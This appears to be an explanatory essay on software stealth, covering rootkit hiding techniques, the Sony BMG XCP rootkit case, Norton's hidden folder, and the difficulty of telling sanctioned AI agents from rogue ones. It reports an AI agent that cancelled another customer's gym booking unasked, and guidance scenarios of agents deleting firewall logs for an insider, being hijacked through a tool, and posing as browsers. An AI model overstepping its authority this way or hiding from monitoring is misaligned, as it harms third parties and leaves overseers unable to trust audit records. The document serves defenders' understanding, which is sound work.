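# Legitimate stealth features in software and the problem of telling benign AI agents from rogue ones

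## Concealment, privilege and detection: the basic ideas

Stealth features let software hide from the people and tools that would normally inspect it, or resist their attempts to remove it. Intruders rely on these features, but ordinary companies have sometimes used them too. In the mid-2000s, a record label and a maker of security software both shipped products that hid files from the computer's owner, and some anti-theft, anti-cheating and security programs embed themselves deep in the operating system. Defenders have difficulty telling harmful uses from legitimate ones because a hiding technique looks much the same whoever uses it. AI agents, systems in which an AI model carries out tasks on a computer over many steps, have renewed this problem because they often do legitimate work by means that security tools associate with break-ins, and some do not identify themselves.

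### How a computer reports on itself

An ordinary program gets its list of files from the operating system rather than reading the disk itself. When someone opens a folder, the file manager requests a list of the contents. The request passes down through several layers of software to the part that reads the disk, and the answer returns by the same route. A task manager gets its list of running programs, called processes, in a similar way. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps the record of active processes, and the task manager displays whatever it receives.

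Windows runs applications in user mode and its own core components in kernel mode. According to Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode*, the main difference is isolation. Each application has its own private memory and cannot alter another application's data or reach the memory that Windows reserves for itself. If an application crashes, everything else keeps running. All kernel-mode code shares one memory space, so a faulty component can corrupt the operating system's data, and one crash brings down the whole machine. Kernel code can also see and change everything that runs in user mode.

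Companies other than Microsoft get code into the kernel through drivers, which are components that extend the operating system, usually so that it can work with a piece of hardware. Some drivers have no special privileges. Microsoft's *Types of windows drivers* gives the example of printer drivers that run entirely in user mode. Kernel-mode drivers are typically arranged in layers, and a higher driver takes data from applications, filters it and passes it to the one below. This design is normal, and virus scanners use it to check files as programs open them. But a driver in the right layer can also change the data that passes through it, including a list of files being returned to the user who requested it.

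In *RootkitRevealer v1.71*, the guide to a free detection tool of that name, the Windows specialist Mark Russinovich (2006) describes how hostile software hides in user mode and in the kernel. In user mode, it can intercept a directory listing and remove its own entries before the application receives it. In the kernel, it can also remove a process from the list of active processes, so that standard tools no longer show a program that is still running. The user sees a slightly shorter list and no error. Microsoft warns customers that after such an infection they cannot trust anything the device reports about itself. Detectors can partly overcome this by comparing two independent listings of the same system, though Russinovich grants that no check from inside a running system is certain.

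Software that hides like this is a rootkit. The word combines "root", the traditional name of the Unix account with full privileges, and "kit". In an essay on Microsoft's site (Microsoft, 2006), Russinovich gives a working definition of a rootkit as software that hides itself or other objects "from view of standard diagnostic, administrative, and security software". This definition doesn't include intent, but many people hold that a rootkit must also be malicious.

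### Four properties that people run together

People who complain about intrusive software tend to mix up four things: whether it hides, whether it pretends to be something else, how much power it has, and how hard it is to remove.

Concealment means making files, processes or components invisible to the tools that normally list them. Windows does this on any disk that uses its NTFS file system. NTFS keeps a set of bookkeeping files, including the master table of all the other files on the disk, and leaves them out of the listings that programs receive. RootkitRevealer skips these files by default because they are harmless and predictable. Locking a folder does not conceal it. The System Restore feature in Windows XP kept its backups in a folder that only the system's own account could open, but an administrator who set Windows to display system files could still see the folder and find out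 what it was.

Disguised software is visible under a false description. When a phone's owner asks for the desktop version of a website, for example, the browser identifies the phone to the site as a desktop computer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 AI agents, six of which also present themselves to websites as something else, in their case browsers resembling Google's Chrome. A site may have a complete record of such a visit and still misclassify the visitor.

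Software with high privilege could do a lot, whether or not it ever does. A graphics card driver has kernel-level privilege on most home computers, but it appears under its own name in the device list, and the owner can usually remove it in a few clicks.

A messaging app that opens every time the user logs in has a mild form of persistence. To do this, a program has to store its code on the machine and arrange for the system to start it automatically. Stronger forms of persistence survive attempts at removal, and the strongest survive a reinstallation of the operating system. Persistence combined with high system rights is called privileged persistence.

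Any of the four can occur without the rest. Russinovich classes rootkits by whether they survive a restart and whether they run in user or kernel mode. This allows for a rootkit that exists only in memory and has no more rights than a word processor, but still hides. An installer may hold administrator rights openly for two minutes and then exit for good. The messaging app persists without hiding or holding unusual rights, and the phone browser stops giving its false description when the phone's owner changes the setting back.

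### Signatures, behavioural rules and anomaly detection

Businesses usually defend their computers with endpoint detection, which is security software on each machine that records activity and blocks or reports what looks like an attack. It uses several methods, which fail in different ways.

A signature is a pattern that identifies something already known to be bad, such as the digital fingerprint of a particular malicious file. A match is strong evidence, but the method misses anything new, and a small change to the file may defeat it. Matching on a program's name is weaker still. For example, malware authors began to recognise RootkitRevealer, a legitimate security tool, by the name of its program file and to target its scans. Its developers responded with a mild form of disguise, making it scan from a randomly named copy of itself.

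Behavioural rules detect a kind of action, whichever program performs it. For example, a rule might raise an alarm when any program encrypts hundreds of documents within a minute, as ransomware does. It would catch ransomware that nobody had seen before, but also a backup tool that encrypts its copies in bulk, because the rule contains no information about who bought the tool or why it is running.

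Anomaly detection starts from a learned or stated description of normal behaviour and flags departures from it. If a payroll server has contacted the same four machines every weekday for a year and one night begins sending data to a fifth, the detector flags the transfer even if it matches no known attack. The detector also flags harmless activity that is new, and an intruder who keeps to the usual pattern may go undetected. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns of this second weakness, noting that someone operating under a false agent identity can evade detection models tuned to normal behaviour.

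None of these methods was developed for AI agents. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published in 2007 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers both signatures and anomaly detection. NIST released a draft revision in 2012 but never finalised it, and later retired the draft.

### What an AI agent is and how it acts

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools over many steps. The model is usually a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to generate text. In 2026 NIST described agents that work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop.

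A language model alone only produces output, and the rest of the agent turns that output into action. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a paper on identifying agents that visit websites, describes the cycle. The surrounding software gives the model the user's instruction and the current state of its environment, such as a screenshot or the text of a web page. The model works out a next step and selects an action. The software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the agent stops. Some agents use a web browser to search, click and fill in forms. Others operate the whole desktop by mouse and keyboard, and coding agents edit files and run commands.

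Where a chatbot ends and an agent begins is a matter of degree. Staufer and colleagues drew the line for their index with four requirements, all of which a product had to meet:

- It can do most of a task independently, though it may still rely on the user for critical decisions.
- It can pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, using tools at least three times on its own.
- It can change things on a computer as well as read them, and can select its own tools.
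- It can handle loosely worded instructions and adapt to new tasks.

They add that words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computational processes and imply no human-like intention.

An operating system generally treats an agent on someone's laptop like any other application. The agent runs in user mode, appears in the list of processes, and acts with the rights of the account that started it. It can be powerful without kernel access, since those rights may cover a mailbox, a company's files and a payment card. An agent's level of privilege therefore depends mostly on which accounts and data it can reach. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives two examples of granting too much: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Some agents can also start other agents to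 handle parts of a job, so the program that an owner approved may not be the one that performs a given action.

### Three questions inside the word "benign"

When people ask whether a program is benign, they may want to know who authorised it, whether it stays within that authorisation, or whether it does harm. A program can be satisfactory in one of these respects and not in another. A sanctioned agent is one that the responsible person or organisation has authorised to run. A rogue agent is one that acts outside its authorisation, whether because of its own choices, because someone hijacked it, or because someone deployed it with hostile intent. An agent can be both, since one that is authorised to run may still act outside its authorisation.

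In Melbourne in 2026, Andrew Bird set an agent called OpenClaw to book his gym classes. Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI Genie in the Wild* that within minutes the agent reported a way to book weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent replied that it had removed the person in first place while testing what it could do. The gym's system did not stop customers from cancelling each other's reservations. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Bird had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not undo it. Bird said the bot "was not malicious. It was helpful" (quoted in OODA Loop, *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*).

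The agent was sanctioned, because Bird had installed it and given it the job, but it exceeded its authority in two ways. Bird had asked whether something was possible, and the agent acted without being told to. It also removed another customer's place on the waiting list. A missing check made this possible, but neither that nor a clear yes from Bird could have authorised it, because the place was not Bird's to give away.

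An agent can also be unsanctioned but harmless. Suppose an office worker installs an agent on a work laptop without asking the IT department, which requires approval for all such software. The agent sorts the worker's downloaded files into folders by date, sends nothing off the machine, and then stops. The IT department has good reason to want to know about it, but "rogue" would be an odd word for it, since it did exactly what its user asked and nobody meant any harm.

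Agents that stay within bounds can also cause harm. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants are struggling to manage automated reservation requests, a problem that emerged alongside the British launch of Muse, a personal agent from Meta. A diner is entitled to have an assistant ask for a table, but many such requests at once can impose work and costs that the restaurant never agreed to.

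An agent's technical permissions often allow more than anyone intended, so they don't settle whether an action is legitimate either. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an agent that installs software updates has broad rights to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider has no authority over those logs, but the agent's permissions allow it to delete them, so it does both. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. Each action goes through under the agent's own trusted identity, so the audit log, the record of who did what and when, looks legitimate and delays discovery.

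## The Sony BMG copy-protection rootkit of 2005

In 2005 Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, sold music CDs that installed a copy-protection program called XCP (extended copy protection) on Windows computers. This is the best-known case of a company hiding software from its own customers. XCP hid its files, gave some of its parts misleading names, ran partly in the kernel, where it had high privileges, and came without an uninstaller.

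### What XCP was for

A record company cannot encrypt the music on a CD, because ordinary CD players would then be unable to play it. In *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security*, Princeton computer scientists Felten and Halderman explain that the industry instead left the music readable and added software to the disc that installs itself on a computer and interferes with copying. They examined two such systems on Sony BMG discs: XCP, written by the British company First 4 Internet, and MediaMax, from the American company SunnComm.

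When a buyer put an XCP disc into a Windows computer, Windows automatically started a program from the disc. The program displayed a licence agreement and ejected the disc if the buyer refused. If the buyer accepted, it installed several drivers and opened a special music player. From then on, whenever another program such as iTunes tried to read the disc, the drivers gave it random noise instead of music. The special player could still read the disc and would make up to three copies, which could not be copied. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal*, Thomas Hesse, who ran Sony BMG's digital business, blamed the ripping and burning of CDs for two-thirds of all piracy.

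Buyers gained nothing from the drivers and had good reason to delete them. They could also have escaped the three-copy limit by finding and resetting the file that kept count. First 4 Internet hid both the drivers and the file. Felten and Halderman argue that designers of copy protection have to get unwanted software onto a computer and then stop the owner from removing it, and that spyware authors face the same two problems and tend to solve them the same way. As evidence they point to MediaMax, a rival company's system that had no rootkit but also resisted removal. It left software on the computers of people who had rejected its licence.

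### What it hid and what buyers agreed to

XCP hid a folder of files, most of its drivers, a background program, and many of its entries in the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. The background program appeared in the list of Windows services under a false name, "Plug and Play Device Manager", which sounds like a standard part of the system. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, later took up the case. Its *Complaint* (2007) lists the false name among the reasons owners had trouble finding the software. Most of the drivers loaded even in Safe Mode, the reduced mode people use to repair a Windows computer that won't start properly.

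Sony BMG's licence agreement asked buyers to accept "a small proprietary software program" that would protect the music on the disc. It did not mention the cloak, the lack of an uninstaller or the player's contact with Sony's servers. Felten and Halderman add that the agreement referred only to the disc in the drive, but that the software restricted every XCP disc the owner played afterwards.

People disagreed about whether clicking "agree" amounted to consent. In Princeton CITP's *SonyBMG and First4Internet Release Mysterious Software Update*, Felten discusses law professor Eric Goldman's view that the disclosure might be legally adequate. Felten left the legal question to the courts, but thought it was common sense that accepting a small program to protect some audio files doesn't give a company permission to do whatever it wants with the computer.

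Anyone who found and deleted the hidden files was likely to lose the use of the CD drive. To interfere with copying, XCP had added one of its own drivers to the chain of drivers that operates the CD drive. Windows keeps a record of the drivers in that chain and will not start the device if one is missing. Deleting the driver's file left the record unchanged, so the drive failed to start and no longer appeared in Windows. Users could not correct the record through any ordinary Windows settings screen.

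### How Russinovich traced it to a music disc

John Guarino, who ran a two-man computer repair business in Manhattan, came across XCP before anyone had identified it. In the summer of 2005 he kept finding the same strangely named entries on customers' computers. His antivirus software did not flag them, and when he removed them the CD drives stopped working, so he usually had to reinstall Windows. On 30 September he found the entries on his own computer and remembered he had just played a copy-protected album by the singer Amerie. He sent his records to F-Secure, the Finnish security company whose software he had used to find the entries. F-Secure bought a protected disc and confirmed the rootkit. MIT Technology Review reports that F-Secure warned Sony on 17 October, but Pollstar, citing Business Week, reports that Sony BMG first learned of the problem on 4 October.

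Russinovich found the software independently in the last week of October, while testing a new version of RootkitRevealer. On one of his computers, the tool's two listings of the system disagreed, and it reported a hidden folder, several hidden drivers and a hidden program. He was careful about what he installed, so he might at first have suspected a bug in his tool if the file names had not looked so odd.

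His standard tools for listing running and automatically starting programs showed nothing. He then examined the kernel and found a driver intercepting several of the functions Windows uses to list files, settings and processes. After he disabled the driver and restarted the computer, the hidden files appeared, and most contained the name First 4 Internet. He looked the company up, learned that it sold copy protection to record labels, and remembered buying *Get Right with the Man*, a Sony BMG album by the Van Zant brothers. When he played the disc, the formerly hidden program became busier, and he confirmed that it was exchanging data with the disc's music player.

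Russinovich published the story on his blog on 31 October, and Hettinga (2005), in *Sony's "DRM" Rootkit*, forwarded the full text to a cryptography mailing list. RootkitRevealer had shown only that something was hidden. Russinovich, a leading Windows expert, still had to find out what it was and who had made it, which took seven tools he had made himself, according to eWeek's *Security Vendors Clueless Over Rootkit Invasion*.

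### A hiding place open to anyone

XCP's cloak hid every file, folder, registry entry and running program whose name began with a particular short prefix, whether or not it belonged to XCP. Russinovich tested this by adding the prefix to the name of a copy of Notepad, the Windows text editor, and the copy vanished from view. Any other program could be hidden in the same way, including one unknown to Sony BMG and First 4 Internet.

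Players of the online game *World of Warcraft* were among the first to exploit the cloak. The game came with software that searched players' computers for cheating tools, and players discovered that it could not detect tools that used the prefix. Schneier relayed reports of the trick in *Sony Secretly Installs Rootkit on Computers*, and Russinovich was writing about it by 4 November, four days after his first post. On 10 November, antivirus companies found the first malicious program to use the cloak. It was a Trojan, a harmful program disguised as a harmless one, and it let outsiders take control of a computer. MIT Technology Review reports that it did not spread far.

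Russinovich (2005), in *Inside Sony's rootkit*, thought the press had exaggerated this danger, since a virus could just as easily bring its own rootkit. However, installing a rootkit in the kernel normally takes administrator rights, and Felten and Halderman point out that XCP's cloak would hide any hostile program, regardless of its privileges. The cloak therefore let intruders without those rights hide in a way they otherwise could not have.

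Russinovich was more worried about flaws in the hidden software itself, because an administrator can update or remove a faulty program only after learning that it is there. He found that the cloaking driver failed to check some of the data that applications passed to it, and bad data could crash the whole computer. The owner would have had no obvious way to connect the crashes with a music CD.

### How far it spread

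Counts of the affected discs vary, partly because some counts include discs with MediaMax. The Register's *Researcher* (2006) gives 52 titles with XCP and, from Sony's statements, about 4.7 million discs made and 2.1 million sold. The FTC later put XCP sales at about 3 million. According to the State of New Jersey (2006), Sony BMG agreed in a settlement with several states that it had distributed 79 titles with XCP or MediaMax between January and November 2005.

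Sales figures don't show how many buyers played the discs on a computer. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky estimated XCP's spread from traces it left on the internet. Before the music player could contact Sony, the computer had to look up the address of Sony's server through a name server, a machine that translates website names into numerical addresses, often for a whole network. Name servers store recent lookups for a while, and outsiders can check many of them for those records. Kaminsky checked about three million name servers for lookups of the addresses that XCP used.

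Kaminsky (2005), in *Welcome To Planet Sony*, reported that at least 568,200 name servers had handled lookups for addresses tied to Sony BMG's copy-protection software. He excluded another 353,200 because they forwarded his queries to other servers, which could have created false traces. He repeated the survey in the second half of December and found traces on 350,000 servers, some of them on military and government networks. Kaminsky credited much of the fall to Sony BMG, which had begun using the banner in its music player to tell owners about an uninstaller. But the two totals are not strictly comparable, because he looked for three addresses in the first survey and only one in the second.

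Both surveys counted name servers, and nobody outside the companies could convert that into a number of computers. One server might represent a single infected machine or hundreds. Shostack + Friends Blog's *568,200 DNS servers Know Sony* (2005) points out that a laptop that moved between networks could leave traces on several servers. Schneier, in *Still More on Sony's DRM Rootkit*, found the method sound but doubted that enough people had played these albums on a computer to produce such a total. An informal poll of network managers at American universities found only a handful of machines, according to eWeek's *Sony Suspends Rootkit DRM Technology*. Kaminsky claimed only that there were somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of victims. With two or three million discs sold, the lower part of that range is easy to believe.

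### Sony's first defence and the faulty uninstaller

Sony BMG and First 4 Internet at first denied there was a problem. In Tom's Hardware's *Sony BMG's DRM provider does not rule out future use of stealth*, First 4 Internet's chief executive, Matthew Gilliat-Smith, calls the software benign and the affair a "storm in a teacup". Hesse told National Public Radio on 4 November that most people "don't even know what a rootkit is", and asked why they should care.

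The companies released a patch that removed the cloak but left the copy protection running. In *More on Sony* (2005), Russinovich warned that the patch itself could crash Windows, because it removed the cloaking driver from memory while the computer was running, when another program might be using the driver's code. First 4 Internet dismissed this as "pure conjecture". Russinovich replied in another post with a step-by-step account of how the crash would happen, though he accepted that the chance was fairly small.

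First 4 Internet also said that the music player only fetched new banner images and sent back no information about the customer. But Russinovich had recorded the traffic and seen the player send Sony a number that apparently identified the disc. Sony's servers could therefore log which album someone played, when, and from which internet address, although he doubted that Sony was using the data. The FTC later supported his account, saying that the player sent the computer's internet address and a number identifying the album, and that the servers recorded the date and time.

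Owners who wanted to remove XCP completely had to fill in a web form, wait for an email, fill in a second form and wait again. The uninstaller they eventually received installed a small component that could download and run code from the internet without checking where it came from. The component stayed on the computer after the uninstaller had finished, and any malicious website the owner visited could use it to take over the machine.

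Matti Nikki, a Finnish computer science student, discovered the flaw in Sony BMG's uninstaller. Felten and Halderman confirmed it on 15 November and judged it far more dangerous than the rootkit. *Archives for November 2005* (2005), from their blog Freedom to Tinker, announces a free tool by Halderman and Jeff Dwoskin that disabled the flawed component. Sony BMG withdrew the uninstaller and later issued a safer one. MediaMax's developers had made the same mistake in their own uninstaller.

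### Why security companies were slow

Most antivirus products gave owners little help during the first week. F-Secure had built rootkit detection into its main product, but eWeek reports that Symantec, McAfee and Trend Micro had no real equivalent. *Real Story of the Rogue Rootkit* (Schneier, 2005) reports that McAfee added detection on 9 November and Symantec released a removal tool on 11 November. Both removed the cloak but left the copy protection in place.

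Microsoft took the same approach. Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft to Zap Sony DRM Rootkit*, reported its decision on 12 November. Garms, in *Sony DRM Rootkit*, explained for Microsoft's anti-malware team that the company applied objective criteria to all software and that rootkits harmed the security, reliability and performance of customers' machines. Five days later, Allred and Mador (2005), in *Sony rootkit signatures now available*, stressed that Microsoft was removing only the rootkit component. Microsoft could therefore respond to the rootkit's effects on computers without judging whether the copy protection was legitimate.

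Schneier accused the security industry of colluding with big media companies, and argued that this rootkit was "legitimate" only because its author was a multinational corporation. Some of his figures were too high. He wrote that security companies had had over a year to notice XCP, but the FTC dates the first sales to April 2005, about six months before Russinovich's post. He also treated Kaminsky's half a million name servers as half a million infected computers.

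The evidence is better for his claim that security companies gave a corporate author special treatment. Symantec did not class XCP as malware at first, and later said the rootkit hid "a legitimate application". First 4 Internet said it had worked with Symantec and other large antivirus companies to make sure the cloak was not a risk, according to a news story quoted by Princeton CITP. Even F-Secure's researchers hesitated to call the software a threat, because its purpose was plainly copy protection, but they changed their minds when they saw what else it could hide. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sony aims at pirates* reports that the software company Computer Associates did class it as a Trojan.

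McAfee and Symantec explained themselves in customer notices published before Schneier's essay. McAfee said it left the copy protection in place because people had reported crashes after uninstalling XCP. This was a fair concern, given what happened to the CD drives of people who deleted the files by hand. eWeek's *Tough Decisions* partly defends the companies. Its columnist thought missing the rootkit was forgivable, since few products could find one, but agreed that the companies should have acted faster once they knew.

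Stevens (2007) gives a commercial explanation that doesn't require collusion. He was writing about hidden software that came with a later Sony product. Thirteen of 32 antivirus programs detected the software, some under mild labels such as "potentially unwanted program". He argues that customers are more likely to complain when an antivirus program deletes software published by a company, and that the deletion may stop a device they own from working. A criminal's program has no customers to complain about its removal, so security companies can delete it without hesitation.

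### Recall, lawsuits and the FTC order

The US government also put pressure on Sony BMG. On 10 November Stewart Baker, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, told a conference on piracy that companies owned their intellectual property but did not own their customers' computers. Sony BMG suspended production of XCP discs the next day, as BetaNews' *Sony BMG Pulling Controversial DRM* (2005) reports. On 14 November it offered to exchange the discs it had sold and began recalling the rest from shops. In a post on Microsoft's site, Russinovich welcomed the recall but noted that Sony BMG had admitted no wrongdoing and said nothing about using rootkits in future. Investigators in New York still found XCP discs on sale late that month.

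Customers sued in at least five states, and Texas sued under its anti-spyware law. By the end of December Sony BMG had reached a preliminary settlement of the main customer lawsuits. Owners of XCP discs could get a replacement, $7.50 in cash and free downloads of the album and up to three others. A year later the company settled with more than 40 states for over $4 million, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Sony BMG Settles CD Rootkit Charges* (2007).

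The FTC announced its own settlement in January 2007. It accused Sony BMG of deceiving buyers by not properly telling them about the software and its limits on copying. It also accused the company of acting unfairly by installing risky software without adequate consent and by making it unreasonably hard to find and remove. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC did not have to show that Sony BMG meant any harm.

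The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007), which took effect that June, requires Sony BMG to state on the packaging of any copy-protected CD that the disc will install software and limit copying. The company must repeat this in plain language on the computer screen and get the buyer's agreement before installing anything. If buyers who refuse the software can't play the disc on a computer, the company must disclose that clearly in both places.

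The order also bans copy-protection software that prevents consumers from readily locating or removing it. The order's examples are hidden files, random or misleading names, and false descriptions, so the ban covers disguise as well as concealment. Sony BMG has to provide a reasonable and effective uninstaller with any copy-protection software, and it had to pay up to $150 to each person whose computer needed repair after an attempt to remove XCP.

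Sony BMG settled without admitting it had broken the law. The order runs until at least 28 June 2027, but it binds only Sony BMG and its successors, and its ban on hiding covers only the copy-protection software on their music CDs. When Russinovich found XCP, two security companies, including Symantec, were also using rootkit techniques in products they sold to the public.

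## Norton's hidden folder and whether concealment is ever justified

Symantec's Norton SystemWorks, a suite of maintenance tools for Windows, hid a folder of backup files. The case is a better test than Sony's of whether software should ever hide anything, because Symantec hid the folder to help the computer's owner and quickly stopped when people objected. The other security company, Kaspersky Lab of Moscow, hid small pieces of data that its antivirus program used.

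### A backup folder that Windows did not list

When someone deletes a file by hand, Windows normally moves it to the Recycle Bin, where the user can recover it. Files that other programs delete often bypass the bin. The Norton Protected Recycle Bin saved copies of those too, in a folder called NProtect on each disk. Russinovich explains in his January 2006 essay on Microsoft's site that Symantec worried people would find the folder, not realise what it was for, and delete their backups. So it used a filter driver to remove the folder from the listings that programs receive from Windows.

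The feature went back to Norton Utilities, a popular product of the early and mid-1990s, according to CRN's *Symantec Denies It Uses Rootkit In Software*. Vincent Weafer, who ran Symantec's security response group, said the company had designed it "for a different era", before so much hostile software relied on stealth.

Rootkit detectors picked up the folder long before anyone treated it as a problem. *Symantec Caught in Norton Rootkit Flap* (Naraine, 2006) reports that F-Secure began hearing about the folder from users soon after it released the first test version of its detector, BlackLight, in March 2005. Users of RootkitRevealer sent Russinovich their scan results and asked whether they had malware. By then, people generally knew that Norton's folder showed up in these scans and called it a "false positive".

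But the detector was correct, because Symantec's driver was hiding the folder. People who called the folder a false positive meant that it was harmless, which a scan for hidden objects cannot establish. *Sony BMG copy protection may be stealthy, but is it a "rootkit?"*, from Tom's Hardware, gives a better example of a false positive. The site's staff ran the tool on their own computers and got a list of Firefox browser folders. They assumed that the folders' names were too long for some Windows functions to handle.

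After the Sony story had died down, Russinovich bought a copy of SystemWorks and tested it. The driver hid the folder from listings but did not block access to it, so anyone who knew its full name could still open it. XCP had the same weakness. He copied his own files into the folder, and they did not appear even in the window where Norton displayed its saved files. An intruder could have stored something there without the owner seeing it in listings or in Norton's window.

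The folder gave malware only limited protection from virus scanners. A scheduled or manual scan, which works through the disk's folders, might have missed malware stored there. But in a statement quoted in *Symantec Gets to Root of Rootkit Controversy*, Symantec said that almost all antivirus programs would catch malicious code from the folder when something tried to run it. That would still depend on the scanner recognising the code as malicious.

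Ratings of the danger varied widely. Evers (2006) reports in *Symantec provides hiding place for hackers* that Symantec called the risk "low" and the security monitoring company Secunia called the problem "not critical". INCIBE's public vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2006-0166* (2006), gives the problem a score of 7.5, or "high". The lower ratings seem more reasonable, because attackers needed some other way into the computer before they could use the folder. ACM Queue's *Symantec's Semantics* found no documented case of malware using the folder.

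Symantec published a security advisory and an update for the 2005 and 2006 versions on 10 January 2006. The update made NProtect visible inside Windows' own Recycle Bin folder, and every kind of virus scan could now check it, as SC Magazine reported. The protected bin kept working. Users could again delete their backups by accident, but Symantec had decided that this was the smaller risk.

### Russinovich's case against all concealment

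Russinovich told Naraine that Symantec had good intentions and had done the right thing by changing the product. But he also said that there is never a good reason to use rootkit techniques, and that Dave Cutler, the original architect of Windows NT, agreed.

His most obvious objection was that malware can hide itself using another program's cloaking, as it had with Sony's. Kaspersky Lab argued that outsiders could not use its cloaking. Its antivirus program kept a checksum, a short value calculated from a file's contents, for each file it scanned. If the checksum had not changed by the next scan, the program could skip the file. It stored the checksums in alternate data streams, a Windows feature for attaching extra data to a file, and hid them while it was running.

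In a reply to Russinovich, Kaspersky argued that nobody could misuse the data its antivirus program hid. It said no other program could reach the data while the antivirus program was running. If someone replaced the data while the antivirus program was off, Kaspersky said, the program would not recognise the new contents when it restarted and would overwrite them. Russinovich accepted that both Kaspersky's and Symantec's cloaks were less dangerous than Sony's, but most of his objections apply even to a cloak that no outsider can use.

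Hidden programs are hard to update and the crashes they cause are hard to trace, as Russinovich had already pointed out about Sony's driver. An administrator also cannot check that a hidden object has the right security settings. Hidden files take up disk space that ordinary tools cannot account for, and they may prevent people from making a complete backup. One reader of Russinovich's essay, who had uninstalled SystemWorks about six months earlier, reported that an NProtect folder still held 3,441 files totaling 560 megabytes.

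Russinovich also worried about what would happen if many companies used cloaking. Each cloak changes how Windows behaves, and he told Naraine that two or three on the same machine could interfere with each other. Even a careful developer would struggle to prevent this by testing, because they cannot know what other companies have hidden on a customer's computer.

Kaspersky answered the point about inventories by saying that nobody can know everything on a computer anyway. Programs store compressed and encrypted data, and he did not know the contents of every file on his own machine, just as he did not know every fact in his home library. The comparison arguably supports Russinovich's argument, because someone who has not read all their books can still count them and may notice one they never bought.

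A reader of the essay raised a related objection, that all commercial software is a kind of cloak because administrators cannot read its source code. Russinovich replied that they could still use standard tools to observe what such software does. He also did not object to alternate data streams in themselves, because Microsoft documents them. He wanted the usual tools to show administrators accurately what is on the machine, which is a more modest demand than full transparency.

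### Permissions as an alternative to hiding

Russinovich advises developers who think they need a cloak to redesign the product. His example was System Restore, the Windows XP feature for undoing harmful changes. Users might also have found and deleted its backups, but Microsoft prevented this by locking the backup folder, System Volume Information, with permissions instead of hiding it.

People who come across a locked folder can look up its name or ask someone about it, but they have no reason to ask about a folder they don't know exists. Permissions also keep out ordinary programs that lack the necessary rights, whereas Norton's driver left the folder open to anyone who knew its location.

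Another reader pointed out that administrators can give themselves access to System Volume Information. Microsoft restricted the folder to prevent accidents, and the restriction still does this because administrators have to change the permissions deliberately before they can delete the contents. Their ability to get in would be a serious weakness if Microsoft were trying to keep secrets from them.

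A better objection is that permissions were not always available. Windows 95 and 98 used a disk format called FAT, which does not support them, and customers could still install Windows XP on a FAT disk. This partly excuses Symantec's original decision. By 2006, however, many customers had disks that supported permissions, and the update showed that the feature did not need concealment on any disk.

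Windows hides some system files by default, though users can change that setting. In IT World Canada's *The semantics behind the Symantec controversy*, the analyst James Quin says Symantec went further and hid its folder so well that a user could not find it. Quin thought the company meant well but was being paternalistic.

### The dispute over the word "rootkit"

Symantec objected more to the word "rootkit" than to changing its product. "It's a hidden folder, not a rootkit," Weafer told CRN. He said rootkits arrive without notice, cannot be uninstalled and hide a broad range of things, while Norton's feature hid one folder and users could remove it at any time. Symantec also stressed that it had documented the feature and let customers turn it off. But the people who sent Russinovich their scan results evidently did not recognize the hidden folder from the documentation.

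F-Secure's Mikko Hypponen thought the protected bin was a useful feature and said that Symantec's conduct was "not nearly as bad" as Sony's. He still called both products rootkits and said that the main difference between them was ideological rather than technical.

Experts did not agree on the definition of a rootkit. In a standard book on the subject, Greg Hoglund and Jamie Butler defined it as code that allows a lasting, undetectable presence on a computer. Their definition did not mention malice. The SANS Institute's *SCORE Security Checklist* instead defined a rootkit as a kind of Trojan that runs in the kernel, which would exclude the user-mode rootkits that Russinovich described. Tom's Hardware thought a rootkit must also open communication with a remote computer, and concluded that XCP did not qualify.

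ITPro Today's *Stealthware!* (2006) argued that "rootkit" should keep its older meaning. The first rootkits were tools that intruders used to gain control of Unix systems and hide that they had done so, and one of the earliest known examples dates from 1994. The article distinguished hiding something from giving someone unauthorised access, and argued that software that only hides things should have a separate name, such as "stealthware".

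Russinovich conceded that after the Sony affair many people associated the word "rootkit" with malice, and he agreed to say "rootkit-like" when a company used cloaking for the customer's benefit. One reader accused him of selling out.

Symantec asked an industry group, the IT-ISAC, to work out a common definition of "rootkit", and the group hoped to have one within about four weeks. Eric Howes, director of malware research at the security company Sunbelt Software, told eWeek that a definition based on malicious intent would let companies "hide behind the disclosure loophole". They could mention the hiding in the small print, and it would no longer count as a rootkit. The argument was still going in September 2007, when Reguly (2007), in *Sony*, objected to people calling another Sony product a rootkit.

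Symantec had a fair complaint, since many readers would have taken "rootkit" to mean that someone had broken into their computers. But Russinovich's definition is more useful for detection, because it describes something a program can check. A definition based on intent is little help because a program cannot determine who hid something or whether the owner agreed.

### The case for legitimate concealment

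Hoglund, who founded the website Rootkit.com, was the best-known defender of these techniques. According to Russinovich, Hoglund argued that Sony was justified in using XCP. In Network Computing's *More Dangerous Rootkits May Lurk On Horizon* (2006), Hoglund says that "the technology is separate from the intent" and that Symantec had created no danger. The claim about Symantec is too strong, because Russinovich had shown that outsiders could use the folder, and Symantec had accepted this in its advisory. In ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Jamie Butler*, Butler also said that people could use the technology for good or evil.

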